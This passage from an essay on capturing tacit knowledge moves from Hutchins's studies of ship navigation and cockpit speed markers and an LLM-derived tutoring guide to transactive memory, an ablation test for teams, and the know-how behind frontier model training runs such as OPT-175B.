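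Nonaka and von Krogh (2009) defend the theory against critics in *Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion*, treating tacit and explicit knowledge as the two ends of a continuum. On that view, Tanaka moved one detail some way toward the explicit end. This modest claim is probably true, and "twist the dough" is an instruction that another person can try. But the story became famous for the claim that the baker's skill went into the machine. Collins and Ribeiro, who dispute this, have the better evidence because they compared the actions one by one. The difference would matter to a hotel that replaced its baker with the machine. It would still have bread, but if the flour changed and the dough came out too wet, nobody there might know what to do.

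An observer may also copy things that make no difference. Tanaka had to pick out the twist from everything else the baker did with his hands, and an apprentice cannot tell a useful movement from a habit just by looking. Because a copied habit does no harm, it can persist for years, while a missed detail goes unnoticed until conditions change or the work moves to another building.

### Recording decisions as they are made

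Interviews and observation are poor ways to recover what an expert was thinking on a particular day. Months later she will remember the choice that worked but may have forgotten the two she rejected. If she writes a few lines at the time, a reader can see what she knew, what else she considered and what she expected to happen. Experts can also use such records to correct themselves. When the Glasgow physicists could not get a good reading from Checkhov's sapphire, he learned from his old notebooks that the piece was worse than he had said.

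The most thorough way to put an expert's knowledge into words is to have her talk while she works. Polanyi's account of skill suggests that this could spoil her performance by drawing her attention to the small acts that make it up. The problem should matter less for slow work such as planning than for surgery.

Experts can log only what they experienced as a decision. Workers in a paint shop where one door is always shut would never write "kept the door shut". The computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers understand more about their own program than they could ever document, however careful they are. Keeping a log also takes attention away from the work, and experts have the least to spare on the days that later readers will most want to know about.

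This makes the failure fairly easy to spot. A poor log has long entries for quiet weeks and a single line for the day of the crisis, or it records choices without the reasons for them. For example, an engineer training an AI model writes that she went back to Tuesday's saved copy, but not why she distrusted Wednesday's. A manager can look for both signs within a month of starting the log, while people still remember enough to fill the gaps.

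### Inferring rules from what experts do

If experts cannot state their rules, others may be able to infer them from the experts' decisions. Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky tried this in 1980 with soybean diseases. They obtained one set of rules by interviewing a specialist, and had a program derive another from a few hundred diagnosed plants. The specialist's rules ranked the correct disease first in about 72% of test cases, compared with about 98% for the program's rules. But someone first had to describe every plant using a fixed list of features, so the program depended on a human decision about which features were worth recording.

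A language model can read ordinary conversation, which removes most of that preparation. Cho and colleagues used the collection of tutoring conversations for which Wang and colleagues had interviewed their four experts. It contains 700 extracts from online lessons with children in their first five years of school, each ending with a mistake. Each extract comes with the reply from the novice tutor who taught the lesson and the reply an expert said she would have written instead.

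The researchers gave 320 of the conversations to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a series of steps. In a second version, they limited it to three steps, to match the guide from the interviews. In a third, they gave it no conversations, so it had to rely on its training. They then tested all the guides twice.

In the first experiment, GPT-4o used each guide to reply to 122 mistakes it had not seen, then graded the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, kindness and how human they sounded. For the second experiment, Cho and colleagues recruited people online who had never tutored mathematics. They excluded those who ignored the instructions or failed an attention check, which left 456 participants. Each participant read one guide or none and replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o graded these replies for usefulness and kindness, and Cho and colleagues compared them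 with the experts' replies to the same mistakes.

| Guide | Model's replies: points gained over no guide | Number of novices | Novices' replies: points behind the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 99 | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.47 | 87 | 0.43 |
| Model's steps, written without conversations | 0.43 | 85 | 0.48 |
| Model's three steps, from conversations | 0.62 | 94 | 0.46 |
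| Model's steps from conversations, any number | 0.72 | 91 | −0.09 |

The guide in the bottom row beat the one from the interviews in both experiments, by 0.25 points when the model wrote the replies and by 0.52 when novices did. Both differences were statistically significant. Novices who read the bottom-row guide scored about the same as the experts, but the range of uncertainty (from 0.78 points ahead to 0.61 behind) is too wide to show that they were equal. Cho and colleagues conclude that the model had found know-how in the experts' behaviour that the experts could not articulate.

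Their own further tests suggest a less dramatic reading, because most of the advantage over the interview guide was in kindness. Kindness made up about 60% of the advantage when the model wrote the replies and about 80% when novices did. Neither experiment found a significant difference between the two guides in usefulness, defined as helping the child find and correct the mistake. The second of the winning guide's eight steps is to open the reply by acknowledging the child's effort. About 60% of the novices who read that guide opened with something like "Good try", compared with about 40% of those whose guide the model had written without conversations.

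The interviewed tutors also knew about encouragement, but their guide lists it as one option among ten. A novice with a few minutes to read would find "begin with praise" much easier to act on than a list of possible strategies, so the comparison mixes the source of the knowledge with how well it was presented. The three-step guide also suggests that presentation matters, since the model wrote it from the same conversations and it helped novices no more than the interview guide. To separate the two effects, someone could have a good editor or a model rewrite the interview guide as eight plain instructions and then repeat the experiment.

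The grading is another reason for caution. Judging by the differences that Cho and colleagues report, the experts' replies scored only about 0.04 points above those GPT-4o wrote without a guide, so the scale may not measure what makes experienced teachers good. As a check, eight experienced tutors graded 40 of the replies. Their scores tracked the model's fairly closely for kindness (a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would be perfect agreement) but less closely for usefulness (0.54). No one measured whether children learned from the replies.

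Cho and colleagues also compared the guide with ordinary advice for tutors published online by two American universities and colleges. When GPT-4o followed this advice, its replies were on average about as good as with the guide from the conversations, though less useful and in one case kinder. The guide beat this advice when the model could search all 420 training conversations. The results also depended on the model. With Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model from Anthropic, none of the model's guides helped, and the interview guide did better. With the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, the model's guides beat the experts' replies, but guides written with conversations did not differ significantly from guides written without them. For those models at least, the experts' behaviour may have added little to what the models had already learned about teaching.

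On the other hand, the number of conversations did affect GPT-4o's results. With one to three examples, its guides were erratic and the replies scored at or below the experts' level. With more, the replies scored higher and more consistently, until further examples stopped helping. One would expect this if the model was finding a pattern in the conversations, although the pattern might be fairly simple.

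Cho and colleagues acknowledge that tutoring by text is unusually easy to study because almost everything the tutor does is on the page. Records of other work capture much less of what the worker does and responds to. An operator's log of valve settings, for example, omits the noise that prompted her to adjust the valve. Records also omit emergencies that have not happened yet, so a rule inferred from them may fail in the first one, much as an expert system fails when it applies a well-worded instruction to a case it does not fit.

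Still, the method takes little work where records exist, and it produces a document that experts can correct, which many people find easier than writing one. AI agents could also look up these documents in a skill library while they work.

### Finding out who knows what

Sometimes the knowledge is easy to state, but each person has only a piece of it. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) built an agent to collect these pieces from a company's employees and use them to describe a data table with undocumented columns. The agent began with someone near the bottom of the hierarchy. After each answer, it revised its description, scored it out of ten and decided what to ask next. If an employee mentioned a colleague who might know more, the agent went to that colleague.

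Zuin and colleagues tried this in 864 simulations of companies with 20 to 200 employees. At the start of each, one employee knew everything about the table. The facts then spread through the company like an infection, so that some people knew several columns and most knew none. The agent's final description covered every column in 820 runs (94.9%) and an average of about 77% of the columns in the other 44. The agent seldom needed to find the employee who knew everything, and reached that person in only about three runs in ten. Counting repeat visits, it spoke to an average of about nine people in the smallest companies and about 36 in the largest.

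The employees, however, were also language models. The program gave each one a written account of what it knew, so every fact the agent found was already in words. The simulation tested whether the agent could find knowledge, but left out most of what makes knowledge tacit. Real employees forget, guard their position or do not realise that what they know is unusual. The 94.9% also comes from a lenient test, which counted a column as recovered if the description mentioned it. Another model graded the descriptions against the originals and gave them 4.4 out of 5 for faithfulness but only 2.7 for coherence. Zuin and colleagues say they have begun using the agent with real staff at Kunumi, the Brazilian company where they work, and that early results are encouraging, but they give no figures.

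An agent like this would suit the storekeeper's kind of knowledge, where no single item is hard to explain but there is too much to record. It can ask two hundred people the same dull question. It would have learned nothing about Fogbank's missing impurity, because nobody it could have asked had noticed the impurity.

### Whether it is only a matter of cost

If language models make it cheaper to write know-how down, more of it should get written down, provided that cost was the obstacle. Economists have argued for some time about whether cost is the obstacle. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) were sceptical of the idea of tacit knowledge, a term that in their view "now obscures more than it clarifies". They held that most knowledge called tacit is uncodified only because nobody has found it worth the expense. They added that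 some of it has already been codified. The members of a group may have learned their trade from a codebook, a text that fixes the meaning of their terms and procedures, and know it so well that they never open it. A visitor who sees them working without a text supposes that the knowledge has never been written down.

The TEA laser case partly supports the economists' view, because a later article gave builders much of the detail that the early ones had left out. The view also explains why companies write procedures for jobs that many people do and rely on memory for rare ones.

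One objection is that a reader who needs a codebook to understand a message may need a second codebook to understand the first. Kimble discusses this objection, which is Paul Duguid's counterpart to Ryle's regress, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*. He answers that people supply the meaning from what they already know.

Nightingale (2003), in *If Nelson and Winter are only half right about tacit knowledge*, draws on the philosopher John Searle to make a deeper objection. He traces the idea of codifying tacit knowledge to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, pioneers of AI who explained thinking as running a program. If thinking were just that, one could write the program down. Nightingale instead ties knowledge to the brain processes that cause people to perceive, intend and speak as they do. On this view, a written procedure can help someone who has the right abilities,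 but spending more money cannot turn those abilities into text.

A defender of the economists could answer that the employer should pay to train the reader too, and count that as part of the price. The claim that everything can be codified at some price would then be true but nearly empty, because most of the price might be for an apprenticeship. It seems more useful to ask how much training a document's readers need. Where they already have it, as with a caretaker's note about a boiler valve, Cowan and colleagues are right that cost is the only obstacle. A weapons designer abandoned a textbook because the subject was "too dynamic". That book perhaps faced both difficulties, since it would have needed constant revision and readers with years of experience.

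An employer can at least work out whether a written guide would save more time than it takes to write. If, to use invented figures, an expert spends 40 hours writing a guide and each newcomer who reads it saves 10 hours, four newcomers must read it to recover the time. At one newcomer a year, that takes four years. If the practice changes after two, the employer has lost 20 hours.

Keeping the guide up to date avoids the sudden loss, but it then takes longer to recover the time spent writing it. With six hours of revision a year, each year's newcomer yields a net saving of four hours, so recovering that time takes ten years. With ten hours of revision a year, it is never recovered. A guide saves more time if a colleague would otherwise have sat beside each newcomer. If that would have taken 10 hours of the colleague's time as well, two newcomers are enough to recover the writing time, not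 counting revisions.

A language model changes the first figure most. If it drafts the guide from existing records and the expert needs only eight hours to correct it, the time saved by the first newcomer makes up for the expert's time. But the expert has to catch the draft's mistakes. An error that wastes 12 hours of each newcomer's time would cancel the saving, and an expert who does a step without thinking may well not notice that the draft omits it.

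## Finding whether understanding resides in people, tools or their combination

Interviews, logs and inferred rules all draw on a person who has the knowledge. In some jobs no one person has it, because several people and their instruments each do a part. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied two such jobs, bringing a warship into harbour and slowing an airliner for landing. He argued that people, instruments and records do some thinking together and that researchers should study them as a single system, a view known as distributed cognition. If he is right, an employer could interview every member of a team before it broke up and still lose an ability that only the whole team had.

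### Fixing a ship's position

On the open sea one person can navigate a ship. Near land the calculations may be too much for anyone to do alone, so a team takes over, as Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error*. Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, describes such a team on an American helicopter carrier that he calls the Palau, and treats it as a single "cognitive and computational system". Up to ten people repeat the same cycle, usually every three minutes. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, summarise it roughly like this:

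1. Two observers, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks through a telescope with a compass scale. For each landmark they read off a bearing, its direction in degrees clockwise from north.
2. They report the bearings over an intercom to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
3. A plotter sets each bearing on a tool like a protractor and draws a line on the chart through the landmark. The ship must be somewhere on that line.
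4. The plotter marks the ship's position where the three lines meet. Meanwhile somebody else measures the depth of the water, and the navigator and his assistant supervise and interpret the results.

In mathematical terms, each bearing β gives one equation for the ship's unknown position, x metres east and y metres north of some fixed point. If the landmark stands at a metres east and b metres north, then

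(a − x) cos β = (b − y) sin β

Two bearings give two equations, which are enough to find x and y. The plotter draws two straight lines and looks at where they cross, so nobody on the bridge solves the equations.

The third line reveals mistakes. Two lines nearly always cross somewhere, so with only two, a misread bearing would give a wrong position that looked right. A third line will usually miss that crossing and leave a large triangle on the chart. If the landmark is three nautical miles away, a one-degree error moves its line about 97 metres, while swapping two digits, so that 057 becomes 075, moves it about 1.7 kilometres.

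The observer who swapped the digits might well miss the mistake. Seifert and Hutchins found that observers often treat a bearing as three digits on a scale, without thinking about where it points. The plotter, who has heard the digits but not looked through the telescope, has to turn them back into a direction.

The navigation teams that Seifert and Hutchins watched made surprisingly many errors, but they caught and corrected virtually all of them. One reason is that novices start with the simplest jobs, collecting readings, and later move on to the jobs that process them. Anyone who receives a wrong number has therefore usually done the job of the person who sent it. On some ships, an experienced navigator also watches for mistakes without doing any calculations. So although nobody can follow everything at once, the senior members may well understand every job.

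A breakdown provides better evidence that a team can arrive at something none of its members had worked out. When a ship entering harbour lost its gyrocompass, the observers could measure a landmark's direction only relative to the bow. To get a true bearing, somebody had to add four numbers: the relative bearing, the ship's heading by magnetic compass, and two corrections for the compass's errors. For example, 40°, 350°, 2° and 14° add up to 406°, which is 46° after subtracting a full circle. Doing this separately for three landmarks takes nine additions, but only five are needed if the heading and corrections are added once and the total is reused.

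Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, describes a team that settled into a stable routine after a rather chaotic search. He argues that the new division of labour came from individuals adapting to what they saw as local demands. In his view, the organisation discovered the solution before any of the participants did, and they may have learned it only once it existed. He examined only one incident, though closely. The case suggests that a group can find a good method without anyone designing it, but it does not show that the group understood the method.

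### An airliner's landing speeds

An airliner's wings are designed for fast flight. As the aircraft slows to land, the pilots extend panels called slats and flaps, which let the wings support it at lower speeds. Each setting has a minimum safe speed that depends on the aircraft's weight. Below that speed, the aircraft is too close to a stall, in which the wings stop producing enough lift. But extending the flaps much too early puts extra load on them, so the pilots have to time each change fairly precisely.

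In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins describes how the crew of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 keeps track of landing speeds. He relied on airline manuals, his own training as a pilot and more than 100 flights as an observer.

Between 25 and 30 minutes before landing, while the crew is not too busy, the pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's weight from an instrument. In Hutchins's example it is 121,600 pounds. She opens a booklet of cards, usually one for every 2,000 pounds, to the card for 122,000 pounds and puts it where both pilots can see it. The card lists a minimum speed of 227 knots with the slats and flaps retracted, 177 with only the slats out and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and a landing speed of 128. She reads the speeds aloud and the other pilot repeats them. Each pilot then slides four markers, known as speed bugs, around the edge of a dial to those speeds.

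As the aircraft slows, the needle on the dial moves back towards each marker in turn. When it nears one, the flying pilot calls out the next flap setting and the other pilot moves the handle. On the final approach, an orange marker indicates the target speed. Its base is about ten knots wide, so if the needle points at any part of it, the aircraft is within five knots of the target. An engineer told Hutchins that the designers of similar Boeing instruments chose the width for a different reason, to make the marker easy to find without ever hiding more than one large mark on the scale.

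| Job | What does most of it | What the pilots still do |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the aircraft's weight | An instrument | Read it |
| Find the safe speeds for that weight | The printed card | Choose the right card |
| Keep the speeds until landing | The card and the markers | Set the markers and cross-check them |
| Compare the present speed with the minimum | The needle and markers on the dial | See how close they are |
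| Match each marker to a flap setting | The pilots' memory and training | All of it |
| Report a wrong speed on the final approach | The pilot who is not flying | One speaks and the other listens |

Hutchins rejects the usual description of the markers as a memory aid, writing that "speed bugs do not help pilots remember speeds". The markers change the task so that it needs less memory, without improving the pilots' own memory, and he concludes that the remembering is a property of the cockpit as a whole. He admits that he could not tell how well the pilots themselves retained the speeds. He also did not compare crews with and without markers, so his paper is a careful description rather than an experiment.

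Neither pilot needs to know why the landing speed is 128 knots. At a given flap setting, lift grows with the square of the speed, so the lowest safe speed grows roughly with the square root of the weight. A crew that mistakenly chose the card for 112,000 pounds would set every speed about 4% too low, with a landing speed of about 123 knots. A pilot could catch this by comparing the card with the weight display a few inches away. But to judge how much of the safety margin had gone, someone would have to know how the speeds depend on weight, and that relationship is not on the card.

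### Knowing who knows what

In a larger group, people also need to know whom to ask. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this transactive memory, an idea he brought to a wide readership in the chapter *Transactive Memory* (Wegner, 1987). If one partner in a couple remembers birthdays and the other remembers when the car needs a service, each can rely on the other's memory as long as they know who remembers what. Wegner later compared such groups to computers in a network. Their members have to keep track of who knows what, pass new information to the right person, and plan their searches around who is likely to have the answer.

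Outsiders can disrupt the way people divide up what each of them remembers. Wegner and two colleagues tested the memory of dating couples and of pairs who were not couples. They expected that imposing a division of the material would interfere with the one the couples already had. The couples remembered more than the other pairs when nobody told them how to divide the material, but less than them when the researchers assigned the division. A manager who reassigns responsibilities in a long-standing team might cause similar trouble.

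*Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations* distinguishes two flaws a transactive memory system can have. People may be wrong about what their colleagues know, for example when everyone sends questions about the database to someone who last used it five years ago. They may also disagree about who knows what, so that two people each assume the other is dealing with a fault.

Large software projects depend heavily on this kind of memory. Bill Curtis, Herb Krasner and Neil Iscoe interviewed staff on 17 of them for *A field study of the software design process for large systems* (1988). One of the main problems they examined was that few people knew much about the field where the software would be used. *Managing Design Knowledge to Provide Assistance to Large-Scale Software Development* (1992) describes a related problem, that much of what matters on such projects is "folklore" that only human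 experts can supply.

Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, cites Curtis and colleagues' observation that no developer understands all of a system. She adds that nobody has to, as long as the team shares enough understanding to change the system safely. A team builds up cognitive debt when it changes its software faster than that shared understanding can keep up.

The original study gives a more mixed picture than the idea that nobody understood everything. According to a passage quoted in C2 Wiki's *Field Study Of The Software Design Process For Large Systems*, many projects had one or two people, usually senior engineers, who took prime responsibility. The systems were mostly military and usually occupied hundreds of people for about five years, so no one could have known every detail, but the senior engineers probably understood how the main parts fitted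 together. If so, losing one of them would have hurt a project far more than losing an average member of staff.

### Storing, computing and understanding

Someone who says that a team or a cockpit "thinks" could be making any of three claims. The weakest is that different people, tools and records hold different information. A stronger one is that the system computes, meaning it gets from readings to a correct result through steps that no single part carries out alone. The strongest is that the system understands what it is doing, and so can explain it, predict what will happen and change it successfully.

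Hutchins makes a good case for the first two. The third does not follow from them, since a pocket calculator computes and nobody thinks it understands arithmetic. Hutchins says little about understanding in this sense. The sociologist Bruno Latour, who reviewed *Cognition in the Wild*, drew the more radical conclusion that cognition has "nothing to do with minds nor with individuals".

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the best-known argument that the mind can extend beyond the head. They imagined Inga, who remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street, and Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Both then walk to 53rd Street. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address, and Clark and Chalmers argue that we should say the same of Otto before he looked it up. In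 their view, a process that would count as thinking if it happened inside the head also counts when it happens outside. They also considered whether other people could be part of someone's mind in this way, and saw "no reason why not, in principle".

Their example concerns belief, and extending it to understanding takes a further step. Alexander Bird has argued that a scientific community can know a result that no living member has in mind, as long as it is in the literature and the people who need it can find it. Kenneth Boyd has asked whether a group can understand something only if most of its members do. There is a fairly simple argument that most members need not. Suppose one engineer can explain a power station's turbine, another its boiler and a third its controls, and by conferring they can answer any question about the station and repair it when it fails. We would say that a single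 person who could do all that understood the station, so it seems arbitrary to deny that the three engineers together understand it.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa think arguments like this confuse a cause of thinking with a part of it. A mathematician may be unable to do a long multiplication without a pencil, but that does not mean the pencil is thinking. They also argue that thoughts have meaning of their own, whereas the ink in Otto's notebook means something only because people have agreed what the letters stand for. This objection works well against notebooks and speed markers but less well against the three engineers, because each of them has thoughts of their own.

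The philosopher of science Ronald Giere took a position between the two. He agreed that a large physics experiment is a distributed cognitive system, since it produces results that no member could produce alone, but he saw no need for a distributed knower. People and instruments produce the result together, but only the people know it and answer for it. *Transactive Memory Reconstructed* finds reason to say that some groups of people work as distributed memory systems, but little reason to think that using the internet extends anyone's mind.

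One of Seifert and Hutchins's examples fits Giere's position. At noon, with the ship directly west of the harbour, somebody asked a novice how much further west it could go and still be back by 1600. He marked off four hours' sailing from the harbour entrance. If the ship was 10 miles out and travelling at 10 knots, his mark would be 40 miles out, and the ship would reach it at 1500, four hours from harbour. The right answer would be 15 miles further west. The novice had used the chart and dividers correctly, but an experienced colleague saw that he had measured the wrong distance. A supporter of the strongest claim could correctly reply that the colleague was part of the system too, but he was the part that understood the question.

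Collins agrees with Hutchins that some knowledge does not belong to any individual, but what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge belongs to a whole society, which is much larger than a ship's crew. In his view, the writing in Otto's notebook is only a string until Otto interprets it.

Collins's and Hutchins's views lead to different expectations when a team loses someone. A navy can send a new plotter who has already learned from other sailors the language of the trade and what counts as an acceptable position. Collins's account explains why he can fit in so quickly. It explains less about what he still lacks and can learn only on that bridge, such as which observer tends to swap digits. Hutchins's method of following each piece of information from person to person is better at finding such gaps in his knowledge.

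Measuring how much a group adds to its members remains difficult. *Transactive memory in small, intimate groups* (2018), a review of work on couples and families, names this as one of the field's two main unsolved problems, along with deciding whether to study the individual or the group. An employer can avoid part of the difficulty by asking only what a team can still do when one part of it is missing.

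### Taking away one part at a time

The ship's gyrocompass failure was an accidental experiment of this kind. An organisation can run a deliberate one while the missing part can still come back:

1. List the people, tools and records that the team uses.
2. Choose at least one thing to explain, one to predict and one to repair. Somebody outside the team must be able to check the answers.
3. Check that the complete team can do all three.
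4. Take away one part. A person goes on leave and does not answer the phone, a tool stays switched off, or somebody locks a record away. The rest of the team attempts tasks of the same kind and difficulty, without seeing the earlier answers.
5. Restore the part and take away the next one.
6. Repeat with pairs, starting with any two parts that seem to hold the same knowledge.

In an invented example, a team runs an ice rink. Amina designed the cooling plant, Ben wrote the program that controls it, and Carla looks after the ice. They have a log of every change to the plant's settings and a spreadsheet that forecasts the ice temperature from the weather and the number of tickets sold.

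An outside engineer asks the team to explain why the plant cools hardest at 4 a.m., predict the state of the ice at the end of a sold-out match on a hot day, and find a sensor he has altered to read two degrees too warm. The table gives invented results.

| Taken away | Explain the 4 a.m. cooling | Predict the ice | Find and repair the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Within half a degree, and one soft corner | 40 minutes |
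| Amina | Yes | Two degrees out, and nobody noticed | One hour |
| Ben | Yes, from the log | As before | Found, but nobody could set up the new sensor |
| Carla | Yes | Right on average, but missed the soft corner | Not found that day |
| The spreadsheet | Yes | Amina's hand calculation was one degree out | 40 minutes |
| The log | Yes, from Ben | As before | 40 minutes |
| Ben and the log | No | As before | Found, but nobody could set up the new sensor |

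The column for the 4 a.m. cooling shows why the pairs matter. Ben had programmed the plant to chill the floor before electricity became more expensive at seven, and had written this in the log. Taking away only Ben or only the log made no difference, so the manager could have concluded that neither was needed. The number of pairs grows from ten with five parts to 1,225 with fifty, so a larger team would have to choose which ones to test.

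The forecast depended on both Amina and the spreadsheet. Without Amina, the others ran the spreadsheet correctly but did not know that it assumed the air dryers were on, and that day they were off. Without the spreadsheet, Amina could make only a rough estimate. It is fair to say that the forecasting was spread over a person and a tool, but only Amina could explain why the forecast was right.

The soft corner is a better candidate for understanding that belongs to a group. Carla knew that the ice there went soft on match days and Amina knew what damp air does to ice, but neither had connected these facts with the nearby doors. After talking for ten minutes, either of them could give the whole explanation. One person can therefore come to understand everything the group understands about a rink. No one person could do this for a software system that hundreds of people worked on for five years,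 so describing what each member understands would leave out part of what the team understands.

Carla's absence had the most serious effect. With the sensor reading too warm, the plant overcooled the ice and made it brittle, while the control room display looked normal. Carla could feel the difference under her skates, yet her employer might not have listed her among the people who understood the plant.

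The procedure has a weakness that Adams and Aizawa would notice. A failure shows only that the team depended on the missing part. If someone cut off the rink's electricity, the team would fail most of the tasks, but nobody would conclude that the electricity understood the plant. It helps to ask whether an equivalent part could replace the missing one. Power from another supplier or a second copy of the spreadsheet would work as well as the original. But another refrigeration engineer would need some weeks to learn this plant, and in that time the manager could see what Amina had known beyond her general training.

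People also adapt. The navigation team found a new way of working soon after its instrument failed, so a team may do worse on the first day of someone's absence than a month later. A short test can also miss losses that would show up only in an emergency. The results are therefore most useful for comparing the parts and deciding whose knowledge to record first.

### Agents that consult one another's memories

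*Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) proposes that AI agents hold part of a group's memory. Some AI assistants already record the decisions and reasoning that come up while people work with them. Under the proposal, each employee's records stay on their own system. If Alice is struggling with a login problem, her assistant can query Bob's records and return his reasoning from three months earlier, with his name attached. Alice and Bob must first agree on which subjects to share. A central server passes on encrypted messages but cannot read them.

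If Bob's records do not cover a question, his system can refer Alice's system to a colleague whose records might. Sundaresan presents this as the directory part of Wegner's transactive memory, updated daily without anyone having to maintain it. He has not built the part that would send new knowledge to the right person. When an employee leaves, their records become a read-only "ghost archive" for a set period.

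Sundaresan tested only whether the software worked. He set up three simulated users on a single machine, wrote their records himself and ran nine scenarios, all of which succeeded. In one, the software retrieved the answer to Alice's question about a "compound registry" from records that Bob had filed under "drug-discovery". The test had no real users and nothing to compare the system with, and Sundaresan says he did not measure any benefit to a workplace.

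He also limits what the system could carry to relational tacit knowledge, and even then to the traces that appear when someone works with an AI assistant. In terms of the three claims, Hivemind would store information across a group and help people find it. At the ice rink, it could have replaced Ben's log if he had discussed the 4 a.m. cooling with his assistant. It probably wouldn't have helped with the sensor, because Carla had no reason to type anything about how the ice felt under her skates.

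A company could find out more by giving some newcomers a departed colleague's archive and others only the usual documents, then setting both groups the same things to explain, predict and repair. With enough newcomers in each group, this would provide the comparison missing from the nine scenarios.

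## Taking an inventory of the know-how behind a frontier training run

The ice rink manager had three people, a log and a spreadsheet to test. A company that trains frontier models has far more of each, and it can't easily remove them one at a time while its computers cost thousands of dollars an hour. But it can go through the training stack and ask, for each layer, what the files contain, what insiders could add, what nobody has noticed, and what depends on the team's current judgement.

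Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organisation, made a rough inventory in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* while studying how AI companies could protect their methods from theft. A company can store a model's weights securely on a few servers, but the techniques and design know-how behind them are spread over code, documents, conversations and people's heads. They identified 44 ways to obtain this knowledge. The experts they consulted thought that routes through people, such as an employee who talks too freely at a conference, were highly feasible even for weak adversaries.

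A method that a rival can learn from one conversation can be put into words. In Collins's scheme it is relational knowledge, which the company conceals on purpose. But the RAND study was about methods worth stealing, which are often compact and easy to pass on, so it provides little evidence about skills that could not be stolen.

Records of actual runs are more useful for that, and a few teams have published theirs. *ML Engineering* (2024) lists public logbooks for several large models and recommends them as one of the best ways to learn to handle an unstable run.

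### Meta's OPT-175B

In November 2021 Meta began training OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights that it hoped would roughly match OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta AI later released its notes and full 114-page logbook along with the model, so that newcomers could see how the work was done.

For *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) took most of their settings from the published description of GPT-3, partly to reduce the risk of instability. They still had to repair the run often. It used 992 graphics processors (GPUs), and over two months hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines. Zhang and colleagues estimate from these two figures that the system also restarted itself more than 70 times. For a manual restart, the engineers paused the run, tested for faulty machines, removed them and resumed from the last checkpoint,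 a saved copy of the model.

*Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes, quotes some of the entries, such as "Node down - requeue for 12.52a". The 12 refers to a lineage, a series of restarts from saved checkpoints, often with changed settings. Lineage 12 replaced run 11, which the engineers abandoned after watching its measurements. A bug in the code that splits each calculation across several processors had wasted some earlier trials.

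The engineers also had trouble with the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. The loss should fall during training, but sometimes it shot up and did not come down. When this happened, they went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. They learned to choose a checkpoint where the loss scale was at least 1 and after which the signals in the model's last layer shrank. The loss scale is a multiplier that stops the hardware from rounding tiny numbers to zero. They also tried a simpler optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

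At top speed, the run would have taken about 34 days, but it took 63. According to the logbook, idle machines cost $2,500 an hour, so leaving them idle for an eight-hour night while an engineer thought about a problem would have cost $20,000. Under that pressure, people often settle for a fix before they understand why it works.

### Choosing the data

Much of data preparation is now ordinary teaching material. Course slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) explain how to turn text into tokens (words or pieces of words), mix sources in fixed proportions and make the result reproducible. They even include tips that people used to get from colleagues, such as a warning that the file system, rather than the tokenizer, will be the bottleneck.

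Choosing the proportions is harder. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes how the company chose a mixture of 30 trillion tokens for the model of that name. It trained several thousand small models on different mixtures and measured each one's loss on private test texts. To rank the mixtures, it combined the results into a single number, where lower is better:

Target = 0.5 × coding + 0.175 × STEM + 0.175 × mathematics + 0.1 × general knowledge + 0.05 × multilingual

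STEM here covers science, technology and engineering. Under this formula, a mixture that improves the coding score by one point is worth choosing even if it worsens the STEM score by 2.8 points. Anyone can apply the formula, but it doesn't include the reason coding should count for half. Microsoft AI says the weights express its own priorities, so they record a judgement that the company may revise next year.

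Insiders could write down more than they have. Microsoft AI, for example, does not disclose its full list of datasets and suppliers, partly for competitive reasons.

Microsoft AI found that a data mixture that wins in a small trial can lose at full size, contrary to what developers often assume. In an earlier generation of models, it compared a mixture that was about half code with one that contained much more science. In small models, the science-heavy mixture did better on science tests. The company then trained two larger models, each with 23 billion active weights (the part of the network that works on any one token), on about 20 trillion tokens. The science-heavy mixture led at first, but about halfway through training the code-heavy mixture overtook it, even on science.

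Microsoft AI suspects the cause was two science sources that were good but repetitive. They made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other. The small models may have learned a lot from them, while the larger one may have run out of new material. Before this result, an experienced engineer at the company could have recommended the wrong mixture in good faith. The company now tests mixtures on models of several sizes and uses each source at most eight times in training.

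### Choosing the architecture and optimiser

Microsoft AI also uses arithmetic to compare designs for the network itself. It trains a series of models of increasing size, which it calls a scaling ladder, and fits a curve to their losses:

L = A C^(−α) + E

Here C is the cost of training, E is the loss that would remain however much the company spent, and A and α come from the fit. If a new design reaches a loss L′ at a cost C′, its efficiency gain is

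EG = (A / (L′ − E))^(1/α) / C′

EG is the compute the old design would need to reach the same loss, divided by the compute the new design uses. Suppose, for illustration, that A = 1, E = 1 and α = 0.1. The old design then reaches a loss of 2 with one unit of compute. If a new design reaches 1.974 with the same compute, EG is about 1.30, so the old design would need about 30% more compute to catch up. A difference of about 1% in the loss can therefore be worth a great deal of money, though nobody could detect it by reading the two models' output.

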